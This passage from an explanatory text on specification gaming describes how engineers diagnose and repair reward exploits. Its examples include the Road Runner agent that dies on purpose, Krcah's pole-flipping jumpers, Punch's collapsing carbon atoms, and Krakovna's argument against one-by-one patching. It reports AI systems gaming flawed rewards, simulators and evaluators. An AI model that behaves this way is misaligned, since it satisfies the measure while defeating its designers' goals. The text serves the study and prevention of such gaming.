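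An engineer can test a scoring window by scoring the same behaviour over a longer period. Doubling the length of the trial halves the average speed of a creature that falls once and lies still, but not that of a steady walker. If this change alone reverses their ranking, the window is at fault.

Testing a change to a reset rule usually requires retraining. The Road Runner agent learned to die on purpose because dying returned it to a familiar part of the level. If an engineer changed that rule, the trained agent would probably keep dying on purpose for a while because of its earlier training. The engineer would need to check whether an agent trained under the new rule still learns to die on purpose.

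### When the results disagree

Two tests can each suggest a fault without contradicting each other, because an exploit with several causes, like the Pokémon agent's flower-watching, stops when any one cause changes.

In the case of the Minecraft agent that collected a useless crafting table, patching the glitch would have stopped the table from appearing, and a better detector would have kept it from earning reward. The patch would protect any future reward from this glitch, while the better detector would also catch other fake items. If both fixes are easy, the engineer can make both, but should retrain after each one to measure its effect.

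Some test results also depend on others. An independent measure of speed is useless if the simulator calculates speed incorrectly, which is a good reason to follow Bista's order and check the environment first. If no test affects the behaviour, it may not be gaming. The policy may have misgeneralised, or the result may have been a fluke of one random seed.

### Krcah's jumping creatures

Finding the right part doesn't guarantee a good repair, as Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show. Lehman and colleagues report that his first score, the greatest height the centre of gravity reached, produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. If such a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 cm and peaks at 14.5 cm. On the same assumption, a motionless tower 30 cm tall scores 15 cm, so towers could win without jumping.

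The fault was in the reward, and Krcah changed the reward to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest:

$$F_2 = \max_t h_k(t)$$

The block that starts lowest is $k$, and $h_k(t)$ is its height at time $t$. A static tower now scores nothing because its lowest block never leaves the ground.

The new formula was valid only if the block that started lowest stayed lowest. The top-heavy creatures on long poles violated this condition by falling head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their high scores looked like success, and the problem became clear only when Krcah watched them move.

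Lehman and colleagues report no third formula, but one candidate is to find the lowest block again at every moment:

$$F_3 = \max_t \min_i h_i(t)$$

A creature now scores only while its whole body is off the ground. The tower scores nothing, and the pole scores only for any small hop its kick produces. Repairing the reward is better than delaying the scoring until the creatures had settled. A delay might also have stopped the pole, but some creatures could have evolved to balance until scoring began, and it would not have stopped the towers.

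Even $F_3$ would leave a loophole. When Sims evolved jumpers, a collision bug threw some of them into the air, and they would have received full credit under $F_3$.

### The carbon atoms

William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms also went wrong twice. The physicists who supplied the energy model hoped for a new structure like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but the search first put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the energy model had allowed it.

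Lehman and colleagues don't give the model's formula. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance $r$, shows how a useful model can have this fault:

$$V(r) = Ae^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}$$

The first term represents repulsion and never exceeds $A$. The second represents attraction and grows without limit as the atoms get closer. At very short distances, attraction therefore exceeds repulsion, and the energy falls towards minus infinity. An ordinary simulation rarely reaches these distances, because it starts with the atoms at sensible distances and the repulsion keeps them apart. An evolutionary search can place atoms anywhere, so it can put them this close together without having to overcome the repulsion.

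The physicists then patched the model to stop atoms from overlapping, and the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law. They had repaired the right component, since the model was wrong both times. But banning overlap corrected the model for one kind of arrangement and left it untested for others. The team could instead have recalculated the energy of each winning arrangement with a slower, more exact method, or limited the search to arrangements like those on which they had tested the model. Limiting the search would have been safer, but it might have excluded the new structure they were looking for.

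### Closing loopholes one at a time

Victoria Krakovna has argued that this kind of patching doesn't scale. She says people who hear about a single exploit often reply that the designer can just close that loophole. One loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but fifty are much less likely to seem obvious, and a designer also has to deal with the ones nobody has found yet.

Lehman and colleagues report repairs in nine of the cases they file under faulty fitness functions and bugs (counting GenProg once and Sims's falling creatures separately from his swimmers and jumpers). The repairs apparently worked in seven of the nine. One change was enough for the networks that ignored their food and for the robots that walked up walls, while Ofria needed two. The other two cases, Krcah's and Punch's, ended with a new exploit.

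This success rate is probably an overestimate. Teams that gave up had less reason to submit a story, and a search that found no further exploit may have stopped too early.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published research on self-driving cars, perhaps because designers had already found and removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. But a subtler fault remained in one racing project, where the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track even when another line was faster.

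Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward patched this way may suit only the agent the designer tested it on. Designers probably train the final agent for longer, which gives it more time to find flaws the test agents missed. Knox and colleagues accept changing the reward after watching an agent if the designer has learned something about the goal itself, or if the change affects only a separate shaping reward.

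A simple calculation suggests how Krakovna and her critics could both be right. Suppose each repair has a chance $q$ of leaving another loophole that the search will find. The chance of finishing within two repairs is $1 - q^2$, which is 75% if $q$ is one half, but the chance that ten independent projects all do so is about 6%. Patching is therefore reasonable when someone is watching and a failed run does little harm, but much riskier when a system has to work the first time.

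The table gives the usual repair for each mechanism, along with one that should cover more cases.

| Mechanism | Diagnostic test | Usual repair | More general repair | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rescore the behaviour, and a minimally corrected version, with an independent measure | Rewrite the formula or add the missing requirement | Reward the outcome itself, and guide learning with potential-based shaping | Nobody can compare every pair of outcomes by hand, and shaping can't correct a wrong goal |
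| Environment | Run the policy in a finer or separately written simulator, or script the trick by hand | Patch the bug | Use more accurate physics, check conserved quantities, and retest every winner elsewhere | Two simulators can share a flaw |
| Evaluator | Hide a channel that the agent controls, or replace the evaluator with a reliable record | Add a missing view, remove a misleading input, or correct the detector | Use decoupled feedback, protected tests, or a program that checks the result | A reliable record may not exist outside a simulator, and agents can exploit checking programs too |
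| Termination | Change the time limit, scoring window or reset rule, and retrain if the agent can affect the ending | Let bodies settle before scoring, lengthen the trial, or change the cutoff | Score several randomly timed periods, and make the algorithm distinguish time limits from real endings | The agent may adapt to the new timing, and correct handling of time limits doesn't fix a bad reward |
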